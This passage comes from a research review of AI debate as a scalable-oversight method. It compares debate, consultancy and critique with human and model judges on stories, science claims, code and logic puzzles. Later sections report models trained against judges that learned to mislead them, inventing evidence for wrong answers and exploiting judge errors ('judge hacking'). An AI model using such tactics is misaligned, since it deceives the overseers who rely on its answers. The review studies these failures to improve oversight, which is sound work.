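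The researchers required this consistency because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards agreeing with each other. The requirement probably makes the false side easier to defeat, at least for a judge who has heard of Concorde. Another weakness is that no outside expert checked the statements. A careful reader could dispute one that the researchers count as true, that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs.

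In the main debate group, 92 people answered a question, read a debate about it and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple comparisons). Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than in the debate group.

The groups started at different levels. Before reading anything, the debate group was less accurate than random guessing, so part of its improvement may reflect an unlucky start. Its accuracy would have risen to about 50 percent if everyone in the group had ignored the debate and guessed again.

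The final result is also hard to distinguish from guessing. The percentages correspond to 38 of 92 people answering correctly before the debate and 53 after it. If all 92 had guessed, a result at least as far from an even split as 53 would occur about 18 percent of the time. After consultancy, 39 of 80 people were right, and comparing this with the debate result gives a p-value of about 0.3. The significant result is therefore the change within the debate group, which does not establish that debate beat consultancy.

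The answers judges changed are better evidence that the debates informed them. After reading the debates, judges kept 89 percent of their right answers and 65 percent of their wrong ones. If they had been guessing again, they would have kept both at the same rate.

Two more groups in the study, with 232 people in total, add to the evidence. They read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent in one group and from 50.5 to 54.3 percent in the other. Neither change was significant after correction, but across all three groups combined, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 percent, and chance alone would rarely produce so many correct answers. This suggests the benefit is closer to 10 points than to 16. Debate's combined lead over consultancy is still uncertain (p is about 0.1), largely because so few people had a consultant.

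In another group, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic, and 58.4 percent answered correctly. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over to the new question, because people who were asked the debated question did almost equally well. But the uncertainty in that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, and with only 89 people, 58.4 percent is not clearly above chance.

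### Keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones

An exchange can correct a mistaken judge or mislead one who was right, and overall accuracy combines these two effects. Both studies report enough detail to separate them.

| Study and format | Right answers that judges gave up | Wrong answers that judges corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
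| Rahman and colleagues: consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Carro and colleagues: debate, three groups | 25 of 157 (16%) | 58 of 167 (35%) |
| Carro and colleagues: consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

In both studies, debate corrected wrong answers no more often than consultancy did. Its whole advantage came from judges who started with the right answer and kept it. When such a judge meets a dishonest consultant, they hear only a confident case against their answer, whereas in a debate someone also defends it. The two studies used different topics, debaters and judges, so finding the pattern in both is more convincing than the uncertain comparison within the smaller study, although neither team set out to test it.

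Debate seems to protect judges from being talked out of right answers. This may be the main help they need when they begin with a reasonable idea of the answer. The protection does little if most judges begin with the wrong answer, and debate left more than half of judges' initial wrong answers uncorrected.

Neither study had a group that simply answered twice. As in the two-turn story study, a second look could explain a little of the change after a debate, but not why consultancy judges gave up so many more right answers.

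### Combining several judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several people would judge a debate better than one. They grouped participants who had read about the same question into 72 groups of three, whose members did not meet. The majority was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Giving more weight to confident members raised the final figure to 65.3 percent. Carro and colleagues present these gains of almost 20 points as the largest of any arrangement.

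Much of that gain follows from the arithmetic of majority voting, which moves a group's accuracy further from chance than that of its average member. If three people are each right 45 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 42.5 percent of the time. If each is right 58 percent of the time, the majority is right 62 percent of the time. Individual members of the 72 groups improved by 13 points, and voting enlarged that improvement.

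Discussing the debate did not make participants more accurate. After one group talked about it for 3 to 10 minutes in an online chat, their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, while their confidence kept rising. Consultancy also made people more confident but not more accurate.

The accuracy of a majority vote also depended on what the group's members believed beforehand. After the debate, the majority was right 83 percent of the time when most members had started with the true general belief about the topic, and 42 percent of the time when most had started with the false one. Adding judges does not help with a mistake that most of them share, which is the problem that motivates Irving's work on systematic human error.

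### The same questions with model judges

Model judges answered the same science and technology questions before and after reading the debates.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, three groups combined | 48.5% | 58.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
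| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma are statistically significant. The paper's title contrasts people, who corrected their judgments, with weaker AI models, which did not. Those models are weaker than the debater, but most of them knew more about these questions than the people did. They had probably seen the facts in training and had little left to learn. The five large models were all more accurate after the debates than the people. The comparison is good evidence that debate can fail to help a judge who already knows the answer, but weaker evidence about how people and models differ as judges.

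The three small models at the bottom of the table also favoured whichever argument came first. Gemma was right 68 percent of the time when the correct side went first and 27 percent when it went second. Carro and colleagues showed every debate in both orders, so the preference did not favour either answer overall, but it left the models' accuracy close to chance.

To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers told models to adopt a true or false general view of each topic. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 percent when it had the false view, but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7 to 5.6 percent. The instructions told each model to answer faithfully from its assigned view and to change its mind if the reasons were strong enough. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these demands may conflict. A model that keeps its assigned view may be following instructions, so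 its failure to change is weak evidence of how a person with a real belief would respond.

Panels of model judges were no more accurate with seven members than with three. Making three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in panels of seven that combined different models, each with a different personal background, but the experiment does not show which kind of variety mattered.

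Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o judge debates about COVID-19 claims between two copies of itself. It was right 69.8 percent of the time, almost the same as people. Accuracy rose to 78.5 percent when the judge took on a participant's background and views and the debaters knew them. Since the judge and debaters were the same model, this does not test whether a less informed judge can supervise a better informed one.

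### Missing text, missing knowledge and prior belief

A judge who lacks only the text of a story already has the skills to understand it, so one verified quotation may be enough.

The non-programmers and the participants in the science study lacked different kinds of knowledge. The non-programmers had the evidence in front of them but needed someone to explain it. An explanation can be checked against the code one step at a time, so debate could do more here than supply information. The participants in the science study mostly lacked facts. They would have understood the claim that the government banned supersonic flights in 1973, but they had no way to find out whether it was true. They were like judges in a hidden-passage experiment where nobody verifies the quotations.

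When one debater asserts a fact and the other denies it, a judge without sources has to decide which sounds more plausible. This may be the main reason why people reached only about 59 percent accuracy on these topics after a debate, compared with 84 and 88 percent in the hidden-passage experiments. The studies also differ in other ways. The science judges were online workers who read a single short debate and could not ask questions, whereas the story judges had more training. Giving the science judges a search engine, or a program that checked citations against trusted sources, would show how much being unable to check facts matters.

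Judges who respond correctly to the same evidence can still reach different verdicts if their prior beliefs differ. Suppose a debate provides evidence that is three times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. A judge who thought the claim had a 50 percent chance of being true should now give it 75 percent. A judge who thought it had a 20 percent chance should now give it only 43 percent, and would still call it false. Failing to switch is therefore not proof of bias, and a debate may need much stronger evidence to change the verdict of a judge who starts out believing the wrong answer.

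The science study fits this description. In the main debate group, accuracy on the narrower questions rose from 61.7 to 70.2 percent among people who held the true general belief, and from 20.0 to 44.4 percent among people who held the false one. The second group improved more but still got most answers wrong. Neither change was significant on its own after correction, and people who start at 20 percent have more room to improve. A belief can also affect how people weigh the evidence, for instance by making them demand more support from the side they dislike. These experiments don't separate that effect from the effect of a lower starting point.

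Judges' prior beliefs can therefore make an easily checked question hard to settle by debate, on any kind of task. Judges in the story experiments had almost no prior beliefs about the questions. This simplifies the experiments, but people would already have beliefs about many of the questions on which they would want an AI system's help.

### Finding a flaw in one answer

The experiments described so far asked a judge to choose between two answers. Argument can also help a person find flaws in a single answer, and two earlier OpenAI studies found clearer benefits from this use.

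Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to write criticisms of short summaries that answered questions about a passage. People found about 50 percent more flaws in the summaries when they had these criticisms. The criticisms also helped with summaries that other people had written to mislead. These evaluators could read the passage and still benefited from written criticism, whereas judges who could read the passage in two debate studies that year did not benefit from the arguments.

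McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to point out errors in computer code. It caught more bugs than contractors whom OpenAI paid to review code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred the model's criticisms to human ones 63 percent of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with it caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones.

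Both studies used models that are now old, and both tested an easier task than judging a debate. If a summary says a character died but the passage shows her alive, an evaluator can tell the summary is wrong from that point alone, without knowing what a perfect summary would say. A debate judge choosing between two answers about a character's motives may have to weigh everything in favour of each. Half of what the debate judge reads also supports a wrong answer, whereas a critic doesn't have to defend a falsehood.

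The people in the two studies probably also had an advantage over most debate judges. The contractors could program and the evaluators could read the passage, so they could recognise flaws they had overlooked once someone pointed them out. A non-programmer who hears that a loop stops one step too early may not know whether the criticism is correct.

Criticism alone may not show a judge that an answer is right. If a critic finds no flaw, the answer may be sound or the critic may have missed something, and a critic rewarded for finding flaws has a reason to invent them. Hearing from only one side can also change how readily people accept an answer. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which concerns code and logic tasks with model judges, notes that a one-sided consultant can make judges more likely to agree with the proposed answer. Overall accuracy may then not show whether judges are accepting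 too many wrong answers or rejecting too many right ones. If whoever wrote the answer can reply, the judge has a way to test a doubtful criticism, and the exchange becomes a debate over a single proposed answer.

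## Model judges compared across kinds of task

The experiments with human judges rarely ran the same procedure on two kinds of task, so the kind of task is only one possible reason their results differ. Researchers can avoid this problem by having a weaker language model judge debates between stronger ones. They can then change only the questions and keep the prompts, number of rounds and judge the same. A model can also answer the same question unaided, after a consultancy and after a debate, without remembering its earlier answers.

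Model judges also make large experiments affordable. Kenton and colleagues ran roughly five million model calls to compare debate with its alternatives on nine tasks.

### Nine tasks, one procedure

Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model from 2024, played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models: Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and the small Gemma 7B. Each task had 128 questions with two answer choices. Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn. For each turn, a debater wrote four drafts and submitted the one it rated most persuasive.

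Three tasks gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see: *QuALITY*, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles), and a version of GPQA (graduate-level science questions) in which the debaters could quote an expert's explanation of the right answer. Five tasks had no hidden text: GPQA in its usual form, MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics with two short programs as the possible answers), PrOntoQA (artificial logic puzzles), and TruthfulQA (questions that tempt models to repeat popular misconceptions). The ninth task used college-level questions about images. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could process images, so the judge on that task was as capable as the debaters.

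Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all nine tasks, but its lead is least certain on the image questions. Kenton and colleagues say in their main text that consultancy did significantly worse than the other procedures on that task, but in an appendix they exclude it when they describe debate's lead as statistically clear.

The comparison with unaided judging depended on both the task and the judge.

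| Judge | Hidden text | No hidden text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) | – |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) | – |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Debate worse | No clear difference (p = 0.11) |

On the hidden-text tasks, every judge did best when it could read the text. Even Gemma, a weak model, did better with the article than with a debate about it between two much stronger models.

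On tasks without a hidden text, the two middle judges are the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to use the debates and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself. Only one of the middle judges improved significantly, and a p-value of 0.037 is not strong evidence when several judges and groups of tasks are being compared. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate offered at most a small advantage over unaided judging on these tasks.

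Debate therefore beat consultancy on every kind of task, but beat unaided judging only on some. Both findings fit the human experiments on public controversies, where an opponent helped mainly by keeping the adviser from talking judges out of right answers, a protection that judges with no adviser don't need.

The debaters' skill also mattered more when the text was hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters by how often they won one-round debates, including Gemini Pro 1.5 with and without choosing among four drafts. On hidden-text tasks, debates between higher-rated debaters led to more accurate verdicts, as Khan and colleagues had found with stories. On the other tasks, the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy both varied less. This is probably because a judge depends on the debaters to find evidence in a text it can't see, but can partly ignore them when it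 has the whole question.

### When the judge misses a correct objection

The logic puzzles look ideal for debate. Each one gives a list of simple rules and facts, such as that Fae is a cat, and asks whether a conclusion follows. One answer is a valid chain of reasoning, and the other is the same chain with statements reversed ("is" becomes "is not", or vice versa). An honest debater only has to point to a reversed statement.

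Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about these puzzles in which the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, chose the wrong answer. The judge made a logical error in 11 of them, and only one loss was due to poor debating by the honest side. The honest debater had often identified the flaw correctly, but the judge didn't act on it. In the story experiments, by contrast, the most common cause of wrong verdicts in debates was the honest side's poor use of the evidence.

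The team also read 12 wrong verdicts on TruthfulQA. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. Two were due to weak arguments from the honest debater, two to the judge overlooking part of the question, and one to faulty logic. In the last, the judge would have needed a reliable outside source. These 24 debates include only failures and are too few to estimate how common each problem is, but they show that a task can split into clear steps and still be unsuitable for a particular judge.

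The judge's accuracy did not change significantly when the debates were cut from three rounds to one, when the debaters took turns instead of writing at the same time, or when the judge was shown worked examples. Asking the judge to reason before answering made no difference or reduced its accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge's own reasoning led it to disregard the better reasoning in the transcript.

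### If the model can choose its answer

Kenton and colleagues also examined open consultancy and open debate. In open debate, one debater argues for the answer it selects as correct, and its opponent argues for the other.

The researchers reused existing sessions for this. They asked Gemini Pro 1.5 each question directly, then kept only the consultancies in which it had argued for the answer it gave. In the debates, they treated the debater arguing for that answer as having chosen it. This is a reasonable model of an honest adviser that is sometimes wrong, but not of one that chooses whichever answer it expects the judge to believe.

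The model chose the right answer for 88 percent of the hidden-text questions, 84 percent of those without a hidden text and 71 percent of the image questions. Judges in open consultancy tended to accept the model's choice whether it was right or wrong. In open debate they rejected far more of its wrong choices, but also somewhat more of its right ones.

On the hidden-text tasks, open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy than open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both, and Kenton and colleagues found that weaker judges did worse with open debate. A supervisor who only wants the best answer from a mostly reliable model may therefore do as well by consulting the model without an opposing debater.

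Two procedures can give a judge similar accuracy but differ in how often the judge accepts wrong answers. Suppose a model adviser is right about 84 of 100 questions. In open consultancy, a judge might accept 90 percent of its answers, right or wrong, and reach the correct verdict 77 percent of the time. In open debate, the judge might accept 85 percent of the right answers and 60 percent of the wrong ones, and reach the correct verdict 78 percent of the time. The judge would then accept about 14 of the 16 wrong answers in consultancy and about 10 in debate. If developers reward the model according to these verdicts, a wrong answer in consultancy is nearly as likely to be rewarded as a correct one.

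### A critic who may agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the paper behind *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal asked whether a weaker model could tell when a stronger one had produced a wrong answer. A proposer writes a solution and defends it. A critic, another copy of the same model, reads the solution, decides whether it agrees, and argues for that view. The weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the exchange, and labels the solution correct or incorrect. The paper mainly compares this setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

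The 976 code problems came from programming contests, and the team tested each program on inputs that the judge couldn't see. The logic problems were the 120 evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows how some grids of coloured squares change under an unstated rule, and the solver must produce the exact result for a new grid.

Simple accuracy is a poor measure here because a judge can score well by accepting nearly everything. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who accepts all 100 is 70 percent accurate but useless for finding mistakes. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1. For each label, correct and incorrect, they calculated

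F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and averaged the two results. For the label "incorrect", a hit is a wrong solution that the judge rejects, a false alarm is a right one that the judge rejects, and a miss is a wrong one that the judge accepts. The judge who accepts everything has an F1 of 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so the average is 0.41. A judge who accepts 60 of the 70 correct solutions and rejects 20 of the 30 incorrect ones scores 0.76.

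The table gives results in points (hundredths of macro-F1). The last column shows how much the critic's opening speech improved the judge's score compared with seeing only the problem and the solution. That baseline is this experiment's equivalent of unaided judging.

| Task | Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Debate minus consultancy | Critic's opening minus solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
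| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | +2.3 |

Only the gains in the top three rows are significant. The logic results are less precise because there were fewer puzzles. For example, the Claude pair's gain over consultancy could be anywhere from 6 to 26 points. For the bottom two pairs, the experiment could reliably have detected gains of about 3 to 5 points, so it rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

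The last column shows the most important change from the 2024 results. For three pairs, the judge did considerably better with criticism than with the solution alone, even though no information was hidden from it. Debate can therefore do more than retrieve missing text. The two studies differ in too many ways to identify why their results changed. The later one used newer models and harder problems, had the proposer write its own solution, and let the critic agree. Weak judges in 2026 were also far better at reading arguments than Gemma 7B or GPT-3.5.

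One reader of the post commented that macro-F1 can rise merely because a judge has become less inclined to say "correct". This is a weakness of the metric. If half of the solutions are correct, a judge that guesses and accepts half of them scores 0.50, while one that guesses and accepts 90 percent scores about 0.40, although both are right half of the time. But a judge that had only become less inclined to say "correct" would also reject more correct solutions. For the three pairs that improved, Elasky and colleagues found that the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while they rejected correct ones about as often as before. The gains are therefore unlikely to come only from judges saying "correct" less often.

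### What separated the successful pairs

Elasky and colleagues found that the results depended on how the critic compared with the judge. Models are often better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this was not enough to ensure that a critic helped. The debater model was better at checking in all five pairs, yet two pairs gained nothing.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better at classifying solutions as correct or incorrect than the judge was when it saw only the solution. In the other two, the critic scored slightly lower than the judge (gpt-oss) or 0.7 points higher (the smaller Qwen pair), so it had little to add to the judge's own assessment.

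The judge also has to examine the criticism. The researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had worked through the solution instead of summarising what the participants said. Judges in the successful pairs did this in 88 to 100 percent of consultancies and 91 to 100 percent of debates. The rate for gpt-oss-20B fell from 82 percent in consultancies to 31 percent in debates, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67 to 53 percent. Each sample had only 51 to 89 verdicts, so these percentages are uncertain by 10 points or more, but the fall for gpt-oss-20B is much larger than that.

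*When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a case in which both conditions held. A contest problem asked for a tree (a branching structure) of *n* nodes in which all the subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposer's program rejected a request as impossible only if *s* was less than *n*. That limit is too low because the subtree at the root contains all *n* nodes and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees contains at least one, so the total is at least 2*n* − 1.

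Without a critic, the judge traced the problem's examples, found no error and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and supplied a case that broke the program. The judge could then work out the minimum for itself and try *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, where the smallest possible total is 5, and it rejected the program. Checking one inequality and one small input was enough, so the judge did not need to know how to solve the problem.

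In a failed case from the gpt-oss pair, the program was correct for every *n* from 1 upwards but wrong for 0. The critic identified this input. The judge drew up a table of checks, but in the row for 0 it cited a special rule that the program did not contain, and it then dismissed the critic's objection with high confidence. As in the logic puzzles of 2024, the debate had narrowed to a point small enough for the judge to check, but the judge made a mistake in checking it.

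Elasky and colleagues present the two conditions as a hypothesis that fits five pairs. The same two pairs failed both conditions, so the data cannot show whether either condition would matter on its own. The three successful pairs also had the highest general ability.

In the successful pairs, judges who saw the critic scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, and they seem largely to have adopted its verdict after checking it. The same reader called this a "scaffolded grader", because the critic was free to agree with the proposer and neither side had to defend something it thought false. The results show that a weak judge can use help from a strong and mostly sincere critic. They are weaker evidence about a critic trying to deceive the judge, which is one of the problems debate was meant to solve.

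More one-sided advice did not help the judge as much as a critic did. On code, Elasky and colleagues tried two independent consultants, each with its own solution. The judge's macro-F1 rose by an insignificant 2.1 points with the larger Qwen pair and fell by 5.6 points with the smaller one.

### Replacing only the judge

Elasky and colleagues used the code transcripts to test the role of the judge's own ability. They gave the debates between copies of Qwen3.5-122B to a new judge, Qwen3.5-122B itself, and left the solutions and arguments unchanged. They also tried simpler instructions for both judges. The researchers had originally urged the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to construct its own test of the program.

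| What the judge saw | 35B judge, original instructions | 35B judge, simpler instructions | 122B judge, original instructions | 122B judge, simpler instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.788 |
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| Solution and critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.846 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.839 |

Scores without a critic rose with a stronger judge or simpler instructions, while debate scores hardly changed. Debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 with the stronger judge, and to a statistically insignificant 1.9 when that judge also had the simpler instructions. This supports the idea that a judge who can check an answer alone has little need for debate.

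It also shows how easily an experiment can exaggerate debate's benefit. With the original instructions, the 35B judge rejected too many correct solutions when it had no critic. Simpler instructions fixed much of this and cut debate's lead by about half, to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider this the better estimate for this pair. They did not repeat the logic experiments with simpler instructions, so those gains may also be partly due to a weak baseline. However, simpler instructions lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores with every procedure, partly because more of its verdicts were in a format the software couldn't read.

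### Whether later rounds matter

For the three successful pairs, the critic's opening speech alone was as useful as a full debate. Scores were statistically indistinguishable, and judges gave the same verdict in 94 to 99 percent of cases. Together with the result of Kenton and colleagues on one-round debates, this is good evidence that later rounds add little when models argue as they normally would. This may be because the debaters have nothing useful to add once the judge has heard a sound objection and checked it.

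Later rounds could matter more when debaters adapt their arguments to the judge. The LessWrong post *Debate with self play best of n optimization* reports early experiments on this, using code, grid puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. The debaters were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the judges were weaker models. To imitate training, the researchers selected among several drafts, a method called best-of-N. Selecting from ten drafts raised accuracy by 20 to 40 percent, but in some settings it also favored drafts that exploited the judge's errors. In those settings, adding rounds of debate reduced the problem.

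That result would explain why rebuttals seem useless in ordinary tests but important in theory. False objections do little harm if critics seldom make them, but if selection or training favours convincing false objections, the proposer needs a chance to answer. The post describes its results as initial. The researchers also found no clear advantage from self-play, in which both sides improve together, over improving the proposer against a fixed critic.

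### How easy an answer should be to check

Debate has the most to offer a judge who cannot check a whole answer alone but can check a single point once someone has identified it. A judge who can already check the whole answer needs little help, and one who cannot check even a single point cannot tell a good objection from a bad one. These results suggest that debate helps when answers are easy to check, but this does not distinguish checking a whole answer from checking a single point.

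The table applies this distinction to tasks from the experiments with people and models. The two middle columns contain inferences from how the tasks work, not measurements.

| Task and judge | Can check the whole answer alone | Can check a point that a debater raises | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, passage hidden | No | Yes, if a verified quotation settles it | Large gain over unaided judging |
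| Stories, passage visible | Partly, by searching | Usually | Small gain, from the snippets |
| Contest code, Qwen3.5-35B | Partly | Often, by tracing one input | Large gain |
| Contest code, Qwen3.5-122B | Mostly | Usually | Small gain |
| Grid puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 4.5 | Seldom | Often, by trying a rule on the example grids | Large gain |
| Logic puzzles, 2024 models | In part | Unreliably | Mixed for tasks with no hidden text |
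| Science and technology claims, people without sources | No | Often not | Modest gain |

Gemini 3 Flash solved only about one in eight grid puzzles alone, fewer than any other judge in the study, yet it gained as much from debate as a judge that solved most of its code problems. Finding the rule behind a puzzle is hard, but a judge can test a proposed rule against an example in a few steps. How often a judge solves problems alone is therefore a poor guide to whether debate will help it.

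A task that is easy for the experimenter to check may be hard for the judge. Programming contests are convenient for research because the experimenter can run each program on hidden tests, but a judge who could run those tests would not need a critic. Similarly, a judge who could run the two programs in the school mathematics questions would see which one gives the right result. These tasks therefore test debate only when the judge can't run the checks that the experimenter can.

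A point that the judge can check helps only if it bears on the verdict. Elasky and colleagues tried debates about mathematics problems but left them out of their main results because models often reached the correct final answer through faulty reasoning. A critic could point out a real error in a proof and the judge could confirm it, but rejecting the answer would still count as a mistake because the answer key contained only the final number. The same problem appeared with olympiad problems from the preceding months, so memorised answers were not the whole explanation. The team suggests grading the individual steps instead, so that the errors a critic points out would affect the correct verdict. The June 2026 revision of their post adds a mathematics setting in support of their earlier results.

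Errors in the answer key cause similar problems. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, debate led judges to accept 90 percent of wrong solutions, compared with 30 percent when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues blame faulty tasks, since a review by language models found problems in 646 of the 1,140. One task asked for a value for every day from a start date to an end date, inclusive. For 1 to 10 January that makes ten values, but the test required nine. When debaters correctly defended programs that produced ten and the judge agreed, this was counted as the judge's mistake. Debate is especially vulnerable to such faults because it draws attention to the details on which a task and its tests differ.

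Explaining results this way can be circular. If researchers wait to see that debate helped before deciding that the judge could check the decisive point, the explanation can't fail. Elasky and colleagues propose measurements that could be made beforehand. Researchers would compare the critic's classifications with the unaided judge's on a small sample with known answers, then read some debates to see whether the judge tests the objections. Predicting results for new pairs of models and new tasks would be a much stronger test than explaining the original five.

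### What model judges can show about people

Model judges are well suited to experiments that change the judge while keeping every argument the same. This is hard to do with people, because no experimenter can raise a person's ability and leave everything else unchanged. Comparing model judges can show that a result depends on the baseline, the judge's ability or the presence of a hidden text, and can identify the tasks that deserve an expensive human experiment. However, model judges' accuracy scores are a poor guide to how people would perform.

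A weaker model's strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's. Even small models initially had more knowledge than the human judges on the science questions used by Carro and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models already contain many of the facts relevant to BoolQ, so hiding the Wikipedia article deprives them of less information than hiding a little-known story does. Conversely, a person might easily notice the reversed statement that Gemini Pro 1.5 failed to detect in a logic puzzle.

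Some differences between model and human judges make debate look less useful than it might be for people. Developers train and test models mainly on answering questions directly, and Kenton and colleagues think models may be unfamiliar with judging an argument between two others. Their model judges also favored an answer because of its position more often in debates than in the other procedures. Training models to judge debates might remove part of this disadvantage.

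Other differences make debate look better. The debaters' earlier training in honesty may have made them poor at defending falsehoods. A judge may also favour arguments from its own family of models. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than Kenton and colleagues expected from its abilities. When the critic and judge are closely related models, the judge may find the critic's reasoning easier to follow, but may also share its blind spots. A person supervising an unfamiliar system would not have that advantage or share those blind spots.

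The evidence is also limited in subject matter, because researchers choose code, logic and mathematics so that they can score the verdicts automatically. Developers most need better supervision on tasks that involve value judgments, ambiguous standards of correctness or work that people find hard to evaluate, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) cautions that these tasks may behave differently.

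Elasky and colleagues plan to publish the saved outputs of their code and logic experiments, so another team could ask people with modest programming skills to judge the same solutions and criticisms. Because the arguments would be identical, any difference in the benefit would come from the judges or from how the experimenters presented the material.

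## Experiments that train models by debate

In most of the experiments described so far, models debated without further training, at most choosing the best of a few drafts. Training by debate adjusts the model after each exchange so that whatever won the judge's verdict becomes more likely next time. The model learns to be accurate if true arguments usually win, but if the judge also falls for long or emphatic arguments, it learns to write those too, and over many exchanges it can arrive at tactics it would almost never have tried at the start. So even if debate helps the judge on a task before this training, it may not help once the debaters have adapted to that judge.

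In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to act as an open consultant on *QuALITY*, choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. Its reward came from another model that imitated human verdicts collected by Khan and colleagues. Thirty-five people then had three minutes with the story to decide which answer was right. They were wrong 42.9 percent of the time before the consultant was trained and 58.5 percent afterwards, which is worse than guessing. The consultant had become hardly any better at choosing answers, but it had learned to pick out or invent evidence for wrong ones. This result counts against Roger's expectation that a trained open consultant would beat debate on these questions, although the model was small and its reward only imitated human judges.

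A judge can be larger than the model it supervises and still be exploited. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics with various judges and no critic. In one pairing, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57 to 91 percent while the model's accuracy fell from 33 to 25 percent. The most reliable judge was exploited least. Across 12 pairings, the eventual damage was more closely related to the judge's initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones than to the gap in ability between judge and model. However, 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations.

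### Debaters trained on stories

Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an early attempt to train debaters. Two copies of Claude 2 each argued for an assigned answer to a *QuALITY* question without seeing the other's argument, and the judge could not see the passage. Each debater's reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured its answer. The judge, also a version of Claude 2, learned from the correct answers to 1,586 questions. After 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions had risen from 73.1 to 77.7 percent. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67 percent.

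Because the judge was learning from correct answers at the same time, the improvement doesn't show that the debaters had become more helpful. Radhakrishnan found that judges were not clearly more accurate when both debaters were stronger. The 67 percent is also high for a judge that supposedly knew nothing about the stories. Probably either the wording of the answers hinted at which was correct, or the model had seen some of the stories in training.

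In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) kept the judge fixed while the debaters learned. They first trained the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts from the two hidden-passage studies, partly because the untrained version agreed with consultants 72 percent of the time. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model. At each turn, a debater wrote two versions of its speech, and the software played out the rest of the debate from each. Training then favoured the version that left the judge more confident in the debater's answer. They trained consultants in the same way, but without an opponent.

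Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points on 433 questions (p < 10⁻⁶). Training the consultants did not raise it, although they went from convincing the judge 36 percent of the time to about half the time.

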